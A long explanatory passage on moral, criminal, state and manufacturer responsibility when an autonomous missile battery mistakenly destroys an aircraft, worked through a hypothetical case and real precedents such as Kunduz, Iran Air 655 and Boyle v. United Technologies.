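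In peacetime, it is harder to justify an autonomous weapon by comparing it with human soldiers. The crews of Torrin's patrol aircraft faced almost no risk from Halvia while its battery was in semi-automatic mode. By switching to automatic mode, Halvia made them less safe in order to protect its own people from a possible attack. That may still be defensible if the threat was serious, but Halvia could not justify it by saying that the crews were better off.

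### What a commander controls

Matthias and Sparrow assume that people must control what a machine does to be responsible for it. Some philosophers reply that a commander can control the risk of harm without controlling who suffers it. Someone who shuts their eyes and throws a brick off a bridge onto a busy road controls whether any driver is in danger, even though they do not control which car the brick hits.

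On a strict definition, people control an outcome if it would happen in all relevantly similar situations in which they gave the order, and would not happen in those in which they did not. There are two ways to describe the outcome of Renn's order:

- The battery destroys this particular patrol aircraft.
- The battery is free to fire, and may destroy something or nothing.

Renn controlled whether aircraft were put at risk, because the battery would fire by itself only if Renn ordered it into automatic mode. Whether this aircraft was destroyed was outside Renn's control, since on a similar night it might have stayed above the clouds, and the battery would not have fired. On this view, Renn is responsible for putting aircraft at risk, but not for the destruction of this one as such.

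Three claims each seem plausible, but at least one must be false: responsibility for an outcome requires control over it, Renn did not control the destruction of this aircraft, and Renn is responsible for its destruction. People who give the reply reject the third. Others reject the first, because they think that luck can affect what people are responsible for, or that responsibility can be traced to an earlier decision, as in the tracing condition. Fischer and Ravizza's guidance control, a less demanding kind of control, offers a way to reject the second.

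Responsibility for a risk identifies the decision that Renn has to defend, which is enough to make Renn answerable, though it may sound like a technicality to the families of the dead. Whether Renn also deserves blame depends on how likely the attack was, how high the risk to other aircraft was, what safer options were available and what Renn could have known. Everyone knows that machines sometimes fail, but this alone would not have given Renn a reason to worry about patrol aircraft that descend and turn towards the coast.

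### Accepting and sharing responsibility

A person could also become responsible for harm a machine causes solely by agreeing in advance to answer for it. Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose offering someone the prestige of an office in exchange for this agreement, which would hold however unpredictable the artificial agent is.

A general who has agreed in advance to take responsibility for a machine's mistakes can reasonably be expected to explain a mistaken attack in public, apologise and perhaps resign. The agreement also partly meets Sparrow's worry about unfairness to officers, because they would have known the terms, provided they could have refused the post. But it does not justify blaming a general who took every reasonable precaution, because an agreement signed years earlier cannot make someone guilty of carelessness.

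Miller argues that there need be no moral gap because several people can be responsible together. If politicians and commanders decided to use a weapon that they knew, or should have known, was unpredictable, they are responsible for the harm. Designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share that responsibility. Miller holds each person responsible for their own contribution and, jointly with the others, for the result. For example, if an analyst identifies a man laying a bomb, a commander gives an order and an operator fires from a drone, all three are jointly responsible for killing the man, although none of them could have done it alone.

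The example is easy because all three wanted to kill the man if he was laying a bomb, and each knew what the others were doing. Nobody in Halvia wanted to destroy a patrol aircraft. But Renn and Aro shared the aim of defending the coast, and they could be jointly responsible for pursuing it carelessly. It is less clear that a Veldmark programmer who left the company years earlier acted jointly with them.

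Miller's proposal for institutions is more useful. Armed forces can design roles with specific individual and joint duties, so that it is clear afterwards who failed to do what. Halvia could require one officer to certify that the battery's software had been tested on foreign patrol aircraft, and another to make sure that commanders had read the results. If either officer neglected this duty, someone would be to blame where otherwise there might have been nobody. But people must be able to carry out the duties they are given. Making Aro responsible for every launch would fill the gap in responsibility only formally, because Aro would have no more time or information than before.

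Some commanders may prefer a responsibility gap. In *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, Filler (2026) thinks the most pressing ethical risk is that commanders will use these systems as a pretext for giving up their responsibility for judgement. He links this to competition with China, which has made hesitation look like a strategic weakness. If he is right, part of the problem is that people stop making decisions they are still able to make. A commander who activates a weapon without asking how it fails cannot use that ignorance as an excuse.

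### Blaming the nearest person

In practice, people often find someone to blame for a machine's mistake, although Sparrow feared that there would be nobody. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how responsibility can fall on a person who had only limited control over an automated system. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Similarly, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and of the people behind it.

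Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water in the system and shut off pumps that had started automatically. Less than two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline attributing the accident mainly to human error.

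The operators made the accident worse, as Elish acknowledges. But no instrument in the control room directly showed the cooling water level, and the indirect reading they relied on was misleading. The plant's managers had known for weeks about problems with a clogged pipe and had chosen not to shut the reactor down. Reports that focused on the operators' mistake drew attention away from the people who had designed the control room and run the plant.

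A military example may be the Patriot officer whom an Army board recommended reprimanding for the loss of the F/A-18 in 2003. The officer may have made a real mistake, but so did the people who set up the standby arrangement.

Danaher tries to explain why people look so hard for a culprit. He cites evidence that people readily see events as somebody's doing, punish wrongdoers even when doing so harms their own interests, and try to make the punishment fit what the person deserves. He argues that as robots cause more harm, people will want to punish someone, but neither the robots nor their makers will deserve it. He calls this a retribution gap. Danaher was writing about everyday robots and did not present the gap as an objection to using them.

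Danaher argues that the retribution gap, in which people want to punish someone but no one deserves it, is much harder to close than a gap in compensation. A legislature can make a company pay for harm it could not have foreseen, or set up an insurance fund, but it cannot make an innocent person deserve punishment. This seems right, although his claim that the makers will not deserve blame is open to the same replies as Sparrow's. If engineers hid a known fault or commanders ignored a warning, people are not mistaken in wanting to punish them.

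The desire to punish also does not prove that somebody did wrong. When lightning kills someone, relatives may be angry and find nobody to blame, but there is no responsibility gap, because nobody ought to have been responsible. Some weapon accidents could be like this. Investigators should reach that conclusion only after examining the design, testing and orders, since everyone involved has an interest in calling the event an accident.

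### Who owes what after the coastal shooting

Whether anyone is morally responsible for the coastal battery's mistake depends on what people knew and could do. The first two versions below appeared earlier, in the comparison of accounts of control. In the third, Veldmark and Halvia tested the battery thoroughly and never saw this error, and neither Renn nor Aro had any reason to expect it.

| Version | Who deserves blame | Who must explain | Who should compensate the families |
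|---|---|---|---|
| Renn knew of the error; Aro could not check the target | Renn, if the risk was unreasonable; anyone who knowingly presented Aro's stop control as a real safeguard | Renn, Halvia and Veldmark | Halvia |
| Renn had not seen the test reports; Aro had the training and a camera | Probably Aro, in part; Renn, if a careful colonel would have asked for the reports; anyone who withheld them | Aro, Renn and Halvia | Halvia |
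| Thorough testing had not revealed the error; neither Renn nor Aro could have known | Nobody | Renn, Halvia and Veldmark | Halvia |

In the first version, Renn's knowledge makes blame possible but not certain. Renn had received warnings of a surprise attack and may have thought a manual launch would be too slow. The strongest case against Renn is that limiting automatic mode to Halvian airspace might still have left enough time to stop a missile. If so, Renn had a safer option and no good reason to reject it.

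Aro's responsibility changes most between the versions. In the first, Aro was in a moral crumple zone, and punishing Aro would protect whoever approved the console. In the second, the camera gave Aro a fair chance to prevent the deaths. Even then, Aro should be blamed less if Halvia had left Aro on watch for too many hours or taught crews to trust the software.

The third version is the only one that might contain a responsibility gap. We can test this by imagining an experienced human analyst doing the software's job with the same radar data. If a careful analyst could easily have made the same mistake, nobody would have deserved blame in that case either, so the software has not replaced anyone who would have been to blame. If any competent analyst would have recognised a patrol aircraft turning away from a ship, we would have blamed an analyst who did not. Halvia would then have to explain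 why it replaced analysts with software that lacked this ability, and why its tests had not exposed the weakness. If it had good answers to both questions, there would be a real responsibility gap, though such cases are probably rare.

Halvia should compensate the families in every version, whatever the law requires, because it put the crew at risk for its own protection and without their consent. Simpson and Müller reach a similar conclusion about a drug company that sells a valuable medicine with rare but serious side effects. The company may be right to sell the medicine but still owe money to the patients it harms.

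Paying the relatives would not give them the answer Sparrow thought they deserved. Even when nobody is to blame, Halvia can tell them who decided to put the battery in automatic mode, what that person knew about the risk and why it seemed worth taking. But it can do so only if someone recorded the decision and the reasons before the launch.

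## Criminal responsibility of operators and commanders

A person can deserve blame for a mistaken attack without having committed a crime. A prosecutor must name an offence, prove each of its elements and show who committed it. This is difficult for war crimes because most require intention or something close to it, and the people behind a mistaken engagement meant to hit something else. *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (Bo, 2025) reported that nobody had yet been prosecuted for a war crime involving an autonomous weapon or other AI-enabled targeting system. Lawyers therefore have to reason from cases about snipers, shelling and militias.

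### Whether a war crime occurred

War crimes require a link to an armed conflict, so suppose now that Halvia and Torrin are at war when the coastal shooting occurs. Torrin's military patrol aircraft would then be a lawful target, so suppose also that the battery, in automatic mode, destroys an airliner instead.

SIPRI (2022) lists what a prosecutor typically has to establish:

- Conduct: a human being did something connected with the armed conflict.
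- A material element: the conduct was a serious violation of IHL, such as making civilians the object of an attack.
- A mental element: the person had the required intention or knowledge.
- A mode of responsibility: the person committed the crime, ordered it, assisted it, or was a commander who failed to prevent or punish it.

Most definitions of war crimes come from two treaties. Under Additional Protocol I, attacking civilians is a war crime only if it causes death or serious injury, while under the Rome Statute, which created the International Criminal Court (ICC), directing an attack at civilians is a war crime even if no one is harmed.

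Nobody targeted the airliner for the civilians aboard, so Halvia's attack may be better described as indiscriminate, meaning one that strikes military objectives and civilians without distinction. *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, 2022) suggests that autonomous weapons are more likely to break the rule against indiscriminate attacks than the rule against targeting civilians directly. Both treaties make disproportionate attacks a crime, but neither defines a separate war crime for attacks that are indiscriminate in this sense.

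International judges have filled this gap in the law by treating some indiscriminate attacks as attacks on civilians. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia did so in the Galić case, as did the ICC when it convicted the Congolese rebel commander Bosco Ntaganda in 2019. Bo points out that a person who attacks civilians directly wants to hit them, while a person who attacks indiscriminately has usually just taken a risk of hitting them. A conviction may therefore depend on whether taking that risk is enough.

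### Intention, knowledge and recklessness

Criminal lawyers distinguish several states of mind, which we can apply to Colonel Renn:

- Direct intent: Renn wants to destroy the airliner.
- Indirect intent: Renn has another aim but is practically certain that the battery will destroy an airliner.
- Recklessness: Renn foresees that this might happen and takes an unjustified risk. Civil-law countries have a similar concept, *dolus eventualis*, in which the person foresees the result and accepts it.
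- Negligence: Renn does not foresee it, but a careful colonel would have.

Additional Protocol I requires the person to have acted "wilfully". The ICRC's commentary says that this includes recklessness but not ordinary negligence. The Yugoslavia tribunal agreed in its December 2003 judgment on Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the Bosnian Serb forces that shelled and sniped at Sarajevo. The judges held that someone who recklessly attacks civilians acts wilfully, and that if a victim's status was in doubt, the prosecution had to show that no reasonable person could have believed the victim was a combatant.

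The ruling would help a prosecutor in Halvia, but the facts were very different. Galić's forces had attacked civilians for almost two years, so the judges did not have to decide how reckless a commander must be before a single mistaken launch becomes a crime.

The Rome Statute is stricter, since Article 30 requires intent and knowledge unless another provision sets a different standard. For a result such as a death, the person must mean to cause it or be "aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events", which ICC judges have read as virtual certainty. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) notes that the court kept to this reading in the case of the militia leader Germain Katanga, declining to extend liability to people who merely foresee and accept a risk (*dolus eventualis*). Some lawyers still argue that *dolus eventualis* can be enough for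 the crime of attacking civilians, which the statute requires a person to commit "intentionally". Most of the lawyers SIPRI cites think that Article 30 excludes recklessness.

The difference is large in practice. Suppose Renn knows that the software mistakes 1 in 100 airliners for an attacker, and three airliners cross the strait in a night. The chance that the battery fires on at least one is about 3 per cent. Ordering automatic mode might be reckless, but Renn is nowhere near certain of a disaster. If Renn leaves the battery in that mode while 500 airliners cross, and each error is independent of the others, the chance becomes

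1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993

A prosecutor could then argue that Renn was virtually certain of destroying some airliner, without knowing which. The defence would reply that Renn still directed no attack against civilians. There have been no prosecutions, so it is hard to say which argument a court would accept.

Bo (2021), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea*, favours an interpretation that includes recklessness, so that it covers people who knowingly accept the risk of killing civilians. Bo concludes, however, that most cases involving people and machines would fail even this lower test. Recklessness requires a person to have foreseen the danger, and working through a machine changes what people can foresee. Sergeant Aro has no particular risk in mind to accept, because the sergeant sees only a symbol and the word "hostile".

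### The operator and the commander who gave the order

Anyone who switches on an autonomous weapon intending it to kill civilians, or orders someone else to do so, is as guilty as someone who kills them with a rifle. In the airliner case, though, Aro contributed by failing to press a control, and the treaties describe war crimes as actions, such as "launching" or "directing" an attack.

Many national legal systems punish a failure to act in the same way as an act if the person had a duty to prevent the harm. Additional Protocol I obliges states to repress grave breaches that result from such failures. The drafters of the Rome Statute deleted a general provision on omissions, and scholars disagree about the effect of the deletion. Bo suggests that operators may have such a duty under the IHL rule that attackers must suspend an attack they expect to be unlawful. Breaking that rule is not in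 itself a war crime, but the duty it imposes could make a failure to act one.

The person must also have been able to carry out the duty. Aro had twenty seconds and no means of identifying the aircraft, so a charge based on failing to stop the launch should fail. With a camera and proper training, Aro could have identified the airliner, but the charge would still require Aro to have foreseen that the aircraft might be civilian and let the launch continue anyway. If Aro trusted the software, that was automation bias, which is closer to negligence.

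Renn is easier to connect to the attack, because ordering automatic mode was a positive act, but the order did not mention an airliner. According to Bo, the lawyer Paola Gaeta doubts whether an attack caused by a system failure counts as the act of the user or commander. If it does not, Renn would not be criminally responsible, whatever Renn's state of mind. This seems too generous in the airliner case, where the battery did what its software was written to do and Renn had released it to fire.

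Evidence of what Renn knew will often come from documents. SIPRI says that users may assume that the people who tested a weapon and wrote its manual acted in good faith, since nobody in an army can check everything. But if Renn uses automatic mode near civilian air routes against the manual's instructions, a prosecutor can cite that as evidence of knowledge or intent.

### The commander who failed to supervise

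Command responsibility applies to commanders who did not order a crime but failed to prevent or punish it. *A Weapon is No Subordinate* (Spadaro, 2023) identifies three elements: the superior had effective control over a subordinate, knew or had grounds to know that the subordinate had committed or was about to commit a crime, and failed to take necessary and reasonable measures. Under the Rome Statute, it is enough that a military commander "should have known", which is much easier to prove than intent.

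Because of that lower standard, some lawyers would like to treat an autonomous weapon as a subordinate. Renn would then be guilty if Renn should have known what the battery was going to do. Spadaro rejects this for several reasons. Command responsibility requires effective control, which means the material ability to prevent or repress crimes or to refer them to the authorities. A commander can switch off a missile battery but cannot discipline it or send it for trial. Command responsibility also requires that someone else commit a crime, and a machine cannot do so because it has no state of mind.

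Two other lawyers, Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias, argue that the weapon's outward act should be enough to hold a commander responsible. They compare the weapon to a soldier who has an excuse, such as diminished mental capacity. The soldier goes unpunished, but the commander may still have to answer for failing to prevent the act. Spadaro replies that excuses are exceptions for people who could ordinarily be guilty, which a machine never could be. This is the better view, and it also avoids convicting commanders of serious crimes merely for being nominally in charge.

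Command responsibility still covers human subordinates, but only if they have committed a crime. Suppose a general supervises Renn, who did not know the software could mistake an airliner for a missile. Renn lacks the mental element and commits no war crime, so the general cannot be guilty of failing to prevent one.

The position changes after the first mistake because, in Spadaro's analysis, the operator and the commander are then on notice. If Renn keeps using the same software in the same way and the battery destroys a second airliner, Renn may have the required state of mind, and the general may be responsible for not intervening. The general might even have to take the system out of service until it is corrected.

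The ICC's acquittal of Jean-Pierre Bemba in June 2018 limits what a court can expect of a commander. Bemba, a Congolese politician, led a militia whose fighters murdered, raped and looted in the Central African Republic in 2002 and 2003. Trial judges convicted him in 2016 as their commander. The appeal judges reversed the conviction by three votes to two, partly because the trial judges had not properly considered how little a commander in another country could do to investigate. They held that commanders do not have to take every conceivable measure, and that a court cannot find that a commander did too little just by listing, with hindsight, what else he might have done.

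Bemba's subordinates were human, so the judgment does not settle whether a machine could count as a subordinate. Under the judgment, a prosecutor would have to name a measure that was realistic at the time. Restricting automatic mode to Halvian airspace is specific enough, but the general could answer that this would have left too little time to stop a fast missile. A general who ordered a serious technical check before allowing automatic mode again would have a good defence even if the engineers missed the fault.

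### Whether the law has a gap

Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015), written with Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic, argues that these rules would often leave nobody to convict. Operators and commanders would be directly responsible only if they deployed the weapon intending a crime. Command responsibility would fail because the weapon cannot commit a crime, the commander may have had no warning, nobody can punish a machine, and the weapon may act too fast for anyone to stop it. Programmers and operators could blame each other. Until the first known error alerts someone to the problem, the weapon could carry out several unlawful attacks without anyone being criminally responsible.

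Human Rights Watch also asks whether an error by one weapon puts commanders on notice about others of the same model. It should, at least where the weapons run the same software, because they will tend to make the same mistake when given the same data.

The report contrasts this with a human soldier, whom a court can convict even if the commander knew nothing. But a soldier who makes an honest mistake commits no war crime either. Kevin Jon Heller, to whom Bo is replying, gives the example of someone who attacks a vehicle after mistaking it for an enemy tank. He argues that autonomous weapons create a problem only if more deaths go unpunished with them than with human soldiers. Bo objects that armies publish too little about human errors to allow the comparison, and that one should not accept the existing impunity as inevitable. In her view, the word "mistake" can conceal a series of connected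 failures by people and machines.

Both are partly right. As with moral blame, software leaves a gap in criminal responsibility only if a person doing the same job would have been guilty. A gunner who thinks a target may be an airliner and fires anyway can be guilty of a war crime, at least under the Galić standard. When software fires on the same doubtful data, there may be no person who had that doubt.

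Another reply is that the law already punishes people for deploying a weapon whose effects they cannot foresee. IHL prohibits attacks whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the law requires. Someone who knows that a weapon is unpredictable and releases it among civilians has foreseen the danger, even without knowing whom it will kill. Such conduct is reckless and would satisfy the "wilful" standard if civilians died.

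This reply also answers part of a claim by the German research institute GIGA (2026) that no one understands or controls these systems well enough to be legally culpable. Renn does not need to understand a neural network to know that nobody can predict what it will do. But the reply works only if a court accepts recklessness as sufficient for guilt, and the ICC probably would not. It also fails if a commander wrongly believed the weapon was predictable, perhaps because Veldmark's manual described it that way. That commander may have been careless, but the war-crimes provisions do not cover carelessness.

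### Military offences and the Kunduz hospital

National military law covers some conduct that the law of war crimes does not. American military law defines simple negligence as a failure to take the care that a reasonably careful person would have taken in the same circumstances. It punishes negligent homicide on that basis, as well as dereliction of duty, which a service member can commit by neglecting a duty they knew or should have known about. If Halvia had similar laws and required commanders to read test reports before using automatic mode, a prosecutor could charge Renn with not reading them. The prosecutor would not need to prove that Renn foresaw the destruction of an airliner.

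Even when such a charge is possible, it may not be brought. On 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, run by Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), killing 42 people. The crew were supposed to attack a different building, about 400 metres away, which Taliban fighters had reportedly seized. The US military's investigation, published in April 2016, found that the gunship had taken off early without the usual briefing and that its crew did not have the list of protected sites, which included the hospital. Communications equipment failed during the flight. When the coordinates led the crew to an open field, they looked for a building that matched the description of the target and settled on the hospital. They sent its coordinates to their headquarters shortly before firing, but nobody there recognised them as the hospital's.

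The investigators found that some of those involved had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. The military nevertheless concluded that there had been no war crime, because nobody had known that the building was a hospital. It disciplined 16 people, including a general, with measures such as removal from command, reprimands and retraining, but brought no criminal charges. MSF considered the penalties inadequate and continued to ask for an independent inquiry.

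The military's reasoning explains why no one was charged with war crimes, but it explains less well why no one was charged at all. A person can be guilty of dereliction of duty without knowing that a building is a hospital. The crew were responding to an urgent request for help, and many people had contributed to the error, so there was a case for leniency. But the armed forces were deciding whether to prosecute their own members, which might have exposed their own procedures in open court. The Kunduz strike involved no autonomous weapon, so it also supports Heller's point that fatal mistakes by humans often go unprosecuted.

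### When the error happens in peacetime

In the original coastal case, Halvia and Torrin are at peace. The missile itself arguably started an armed conflict, since many lawyers think any use of force between states is enough, but the ICRC's 2016 commentary on the First Geneva Convention makes an exception for mistakes. If Halvia promptly admits the launch was an error and Torrin does not fight back, there is probably no armed conflict and therefore no war crime.

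The ordinary criminal law then applies, as it does after a fatal shooting by police. In war, soldiers have a privilege to kill enemy combatants, which would have protected Renn and Aro if the victims belonged to Torrin's armed forces. In peacetime they have no such privilege and would need another defence, most likely that they were protecting Halvia from what they believed was an attack. Legal systems differ on whether such a belief must be reasonable or only honest.

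Peacetime law also punishes lower degrees of fault. Many countries treat reckless killing as manslaughter or a similar crime, and some punish negligent killing. So Renn could be more likely to be convicted for destroying a military aircraft in peacetime than an airliner during a war, even though the airliner might carry far more people.

Halvia's courts would have the clearest claim to try the case. Torrin might want to try Renn as well, because the victims were its citizens, but it would first need custody of the colonel. Renn could also claim the immunity that foreign courts commonly grant officials for acts they perform on behalf of their state, though lawyers disagree about its exceptions.

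### Verdicts on Colonel Renn

The coastal battery has a software defect that sometimes causes it to class harmless aircraft as attackers. The table compares the wartime destruction of an airliner with the peacetime destruction of the patrol aircraft, on the assumption that Halvian law punishes reckless and negligent killing as well as dereliction of duty.

| What Renn knew | Airliner in war, Additional Protocol I | Airliner in war, Rome Statute | Patrol aircraft in peacetime, Halvian law |
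|---|---|---|---|
| Knew of the defect | War crime if the risk was unjustified | Probably no crime unless an error was virtually certain | Strong case for reckless killing if the risk was unjustified |
| Suspected it | War crime only if Renn foresaw civilian deaths and took an unjustified risk | Almost certainly no crime | Negligent killing or dereliction; perhaps reckless killing |
| Had no sign of it | No crime | No crime | No crime, unless Renn neglected a duty to find out |

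If Renn knew of the defect, Renn's main defence would be the warnings of a surprise attack. That defence would probably fail if Renn could have confined automatic mode to Halvian airspace and still had time to stop a missile.

Suspicion is the hardest case to judge. A vague suspicion that software can fail does not amount to recklessness, because every commander has it. But suppose a technician had told Renn that patrol aircraft "sometimes look odd to the system", and Renn chose not to ask what that meant. Some courts treat deliberate ignorance as equivalent to knowledge. Other courts could still convict Renn of dereliction if Halvian regulations required commanders to follow up such warnings.

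If Renn had no sign of the defect and did everything the regulations required, Renn should be acquitted of every charge. Investigators should then find out whether someone else withheld the test reports. That person might be guilty of an offence under Halvian law, but Renn's superiors could not be convicted through command responsibility for a war crime that Renn did not commit.

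## Liability of states and manufacturers

A state can owe compensation for a mistaken attack even if courts acquit every soldier involved. Torrin would have to show that shooting down its patrol aircraft was Halvia's act and that it broke one of Halvia's international obligations. The families of the nine dead could also sue Veldmark, the battery's maker, but some legal systems protect companies that make weapons to a government's specifications.

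### When an attack is the state's own act

Most of the rules are in *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), drafted by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. Courts treat much of it as customary law, although it is not a treaty. The conduct of a state's organs, including its armed forces, counts as the state's own, even when officials exceed their authority or disobey instructions, as long as they are acting in an official capacity. If Colonel Renn had ordered automatic mode against instructions, Halvia would still be responsible.

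The software makes little difference to whether the launch counts as Halvia's act. Renn and Sergeant Aro are members of Halvia's armed forces, and Halvia chose to deploy the battery. Veldmark's errors are not acts of Halvia because Veldmark is a private company, but Halvia is still responsible for its own use of Veldmark's product.

The Commission's articles do not generally require intention or negligence, so whether fault matters depends on the obligation. A state breaches its duty to take feasible precautions in an attack only if it could have done more. IHL also judges attackers on the information reasonably available to them, so an army that hits civilians after a reasonable mistake may have broken no rule. If the battery destroyed an airliner during a war, Halvia might therefore owe nothing for hundreds of deaths.

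Torrin has a stronger claim in peacetime. Its aircraft was outside Halvian airspace, where Halvia had no right to shoot it down except in self-defence. A state that commits a wrongful act must make full reparation, which may combine several things:

- Restitution: putting things back as they were, which is impossible for the dead.
- Compensation: paying for the aircraft and for the losses of the crew's families.
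- Satisfaction: acknowledging the breach, expressing regret or apologising.

Halvia must also end any continuing breach and, if the circumstances call for it, give assurances that the breach won't happen again. Torrin may have trouble enforcing these obligations. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), which hears disputes between states, can decide a case only if both have accepted its jurisdiction. Foreign courts usually grant states immunity for the acts of their armed forces. Most such claims that are resolved are therefore settled by negotiation, and some may never be resolved.

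Halvia might plead force majeure, which excuses a state when an irresistible force or an unforeseen event beyond its control makes it materially impossible to comply. A storm that blows a military aircraft across a border is the usual example. The excuse fails if the state helped to cause the situation or accepted the risk of it. The International Law Commission's commentary also excludes situations caused by a state's neglect, even if the injury was accidental. Lightning that fired a properly maintained missile might qualify, but a classification error would not, because Halvia could have complied by leaving the battery in semi-automatic mode.

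### Accidents and the right of self-defence

The UN Charter prohibits the use of force between states but preserves the right of self-defence against an "armed attack". In its 1986 judgment on American support for rebels in Nicaragua, the ICJ held that only the gravest uses of force are armed attacks, and that their scale and effects distinguish them from a "mere frontier incident". The judges found it hard to classify some cross-border incursions from Nicaragua into its neighbours because they knew little about the circumstances and possible motives. That suggests that a state's intention, as well as the damage, helps determine whether a use of force is an armed attack.

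In *Case concerning Oil Platforms* (2003), the International Court of Justice considered whether the United States had acted in self-defence when it destroyed Iranian oil platforms in 1987 and 1988, after a missile hit the tanker *Sea Isle City* and a mine damaged the warship USS *Samuel B. Roberts*. The court said the United States had to prove that Iran was responsible for attacks on it and that they were serious enough to be armed attacks. The US response also had to be necessary and proportional. The United States failed to prove that Iran had fired the missile, and the judges found the evidence about the mine inconclusive.

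The judges added that a missile fired from more than 100 kilometres away could not have been aimed at the *Sea Isle City* in particular, only programmed to hit some target in Kuwaiti waters. Because the court was dealing with a crowded waterway where ships of many countries were at risk, it makes more sense to read this remark as being about which country, if any, the missile was meant for than to take it literally. A literal reading would help any state with autonomous weapons deny that it had attacked another, since the people who launch a Harpy do not aim it at a particular radar either. Yet a state that released a hundred Harpies over its neighbour would plainly be attacking that neighbour.

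Lawyers disagree about whether an accident can be a use of force. Some hold that the prohibition covers only deliberate force, so a missile that a technician fires by touching the wrong switch violates the other state's rights but is not a use of force. Others hold that the effects are enough, because the victim cannot tell whether the other government intended the launch. The coastal shooting is closer to deliberate force than the technician's error, because Renn had released the battery to destroy attackers.

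Halvia would probably say that it believed it was defending itself. In *Oil Platforms* the ICJ called the requirement of necessity "strict and objective", which makes an honest mistake a weak defence, though some lawyers would excuse a reasonable one.

Torrin would also have difficulty justifying a strike in response. Nine deaths aboard one aircraft might be enough to justify self-defence, because the court did not exclude the possibility that mining a single military vessel could be. But force in self-defence is lawful only to stop or repel an attack, not to punish one. If Halvia admits the mistake and takes the battery out of automatic mode, Torrin will struggle to show that force is necessary.

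### Payment after Iran Air 655

States can settle a claim without agreeing on who was in the wrong. After the crew of the USS *Vincennes* misread their data and shot down an Iranian airliner in July 1988, the United States maintained that it had acted in self-defence but offered to compensate the families *ex gratia*, meaning without accepting a legal duty to pay. Iran took the case to the ICJ in 1989.

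The two governments settled in February 1996, before the court had ruled. The United States expressed deep regret and agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the 248 Iranian victims, without admitting liability. Families received $300,000 for each wage-earning victim and $150,000 for each of the others. The payments averaged about $249,000 per victim, a substantial sum, but the settlement came more than seven years after the deaths.

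The United States paid without admitting liability, so the payment produced no ruling on what a navy must do before firing at an unidentified aircraft. A government may find it easier to pay on these terms.

### Crootof's war torts

Crootof (2016), in *War Torts*, argued that an autonomous weapon might sink a cruise ship or bring down a passenger jet without anyone having acted intentionally or recklessly. She proposes using tort law, the civil law under which people pay for injuries they cause, which can cover unintended harm as well as the guilty acts that criminal law addresses. Crootof notes that modern tort law grew out of the Industrial Revolution, and thinks autonomous weapons may lead to a similar legal development between states.

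Under strict liability, a state would have to pay for certain harms from its autonomous weapons even if it had taken every precaution. Many legal systems already treat people who use explosives this way. If someone's demolition work damages a neighbour's house, the neighbour does not have to prove carelessness.

The Space Liability Convention of 1972 provides a precedent in space law by making a state that launches an object absolutely liable for damage the object causes on the ground or to aircraft in flight. On 24 January 1978 the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954, which carried a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Canada spent about 14 million Canadian dollars on the search and clean-up and claimed roughly 6 million. In 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay 3 million without admitting liability.

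Even under a rule of absolute liability, Canada settled for half its claim. The rule still helped Canada because it did not have to investigate how Soviet engineers had built the reactor. The same rule would help victims of an autonomous weapon, since the state that fired it usually holds the evidence about its software.

Strict liability limited to autonomous weapons could discourage states from adopting systems that kill fewer civilians than human crews do. Suppose an army's human crews kill ten civilians by mistake each year and an autonomous system doing the same job would kill four. If the army owes $1 million for each death the system causes but nothing for reasonable human mistakes, replacing the crews would save six lives a year but cost $4 million in compensation, and a finance ministry might prefer to keep the crews.

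Crootof's *War Torts* (2022), a later article with the same main title, avoids this problem by proposing a regime for armed conflict in general. It starts from the fact that international law gives civilians no individual remedy when war destroys their homes, bodies or families, and that nobody is liable for lawful but unintended harm. If states had to pay for all this harm, the army in the example would owe $10 million for its crews' mistakes and $4 million for the machine's.

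The wider scheme would be fairer but far more expensive, so governments would be less likely to accept it. A state fighting for its survival might object to paying for every civilian its lawful attacks harm, particularly if its enemy started the war and refuses to pay anything. Rich states might also come to see compensation as the price of permission to kill, though this is less likely if criminal liability remains alongside the payments, as it does alongside tort law in domestic courts. Enforcement is probably the hardest problem. States joined the space convention when few of them launched anything and accidents on the ground were rare, and they have less reason to promise payment for something their armies do regularly.

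### Suing the manufacturer

In an ordinary product case, an injured person might argue that the design was defective because a reasonable alternative would have been safer, or that the maker failed to warn of a danger. The families could make both arguments against Veldmark. A design that showed a camera picture on Aro's console would have been safer, and Veldmark might have known from its tests that the software misclassified descending aircraft.

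In the United States, the government contractor defence may defeat such a claim. It comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies*, which the Supreme Court decided six days before the *Vincennes* fired on the airliner. David Boyle, a Marine helicopter co-pilot, survived a crash into the sea but drowned. His father argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. By five votes to four, the court held that a military supplier is not liable for a design defect if:

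- the government approved reasonably precise specifications;
- the equipment conformed to them;
- the supplier warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

The judges reasoned that the government should make the trade-offs between safety and combat effectiveness involved in choosing a military design. If people could sue suppliers over these designs, juries could second-guess the government's choices, and suppliers would raise their prices to cover the cost. The duty to warn exists because suppliers would otherwise have a reason to keep quiet about risks.

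Officials can approve a drawing of a hatch, but it is less clear what counts as a precise specification for a neural network. Suppose Halvia asked only for software that detected 99 per cent of incoming missiles, and Veldmark chose the training data. Halvia would not then have approved the feature that caused the error, perhaps a shortage of patrol aircraft in the data. A court following *Boyle* closely should let the claim against Veldmark proceed. Veldmark would have a much better defence if Halvian officials had reviewed the data and accepted the known error rate.

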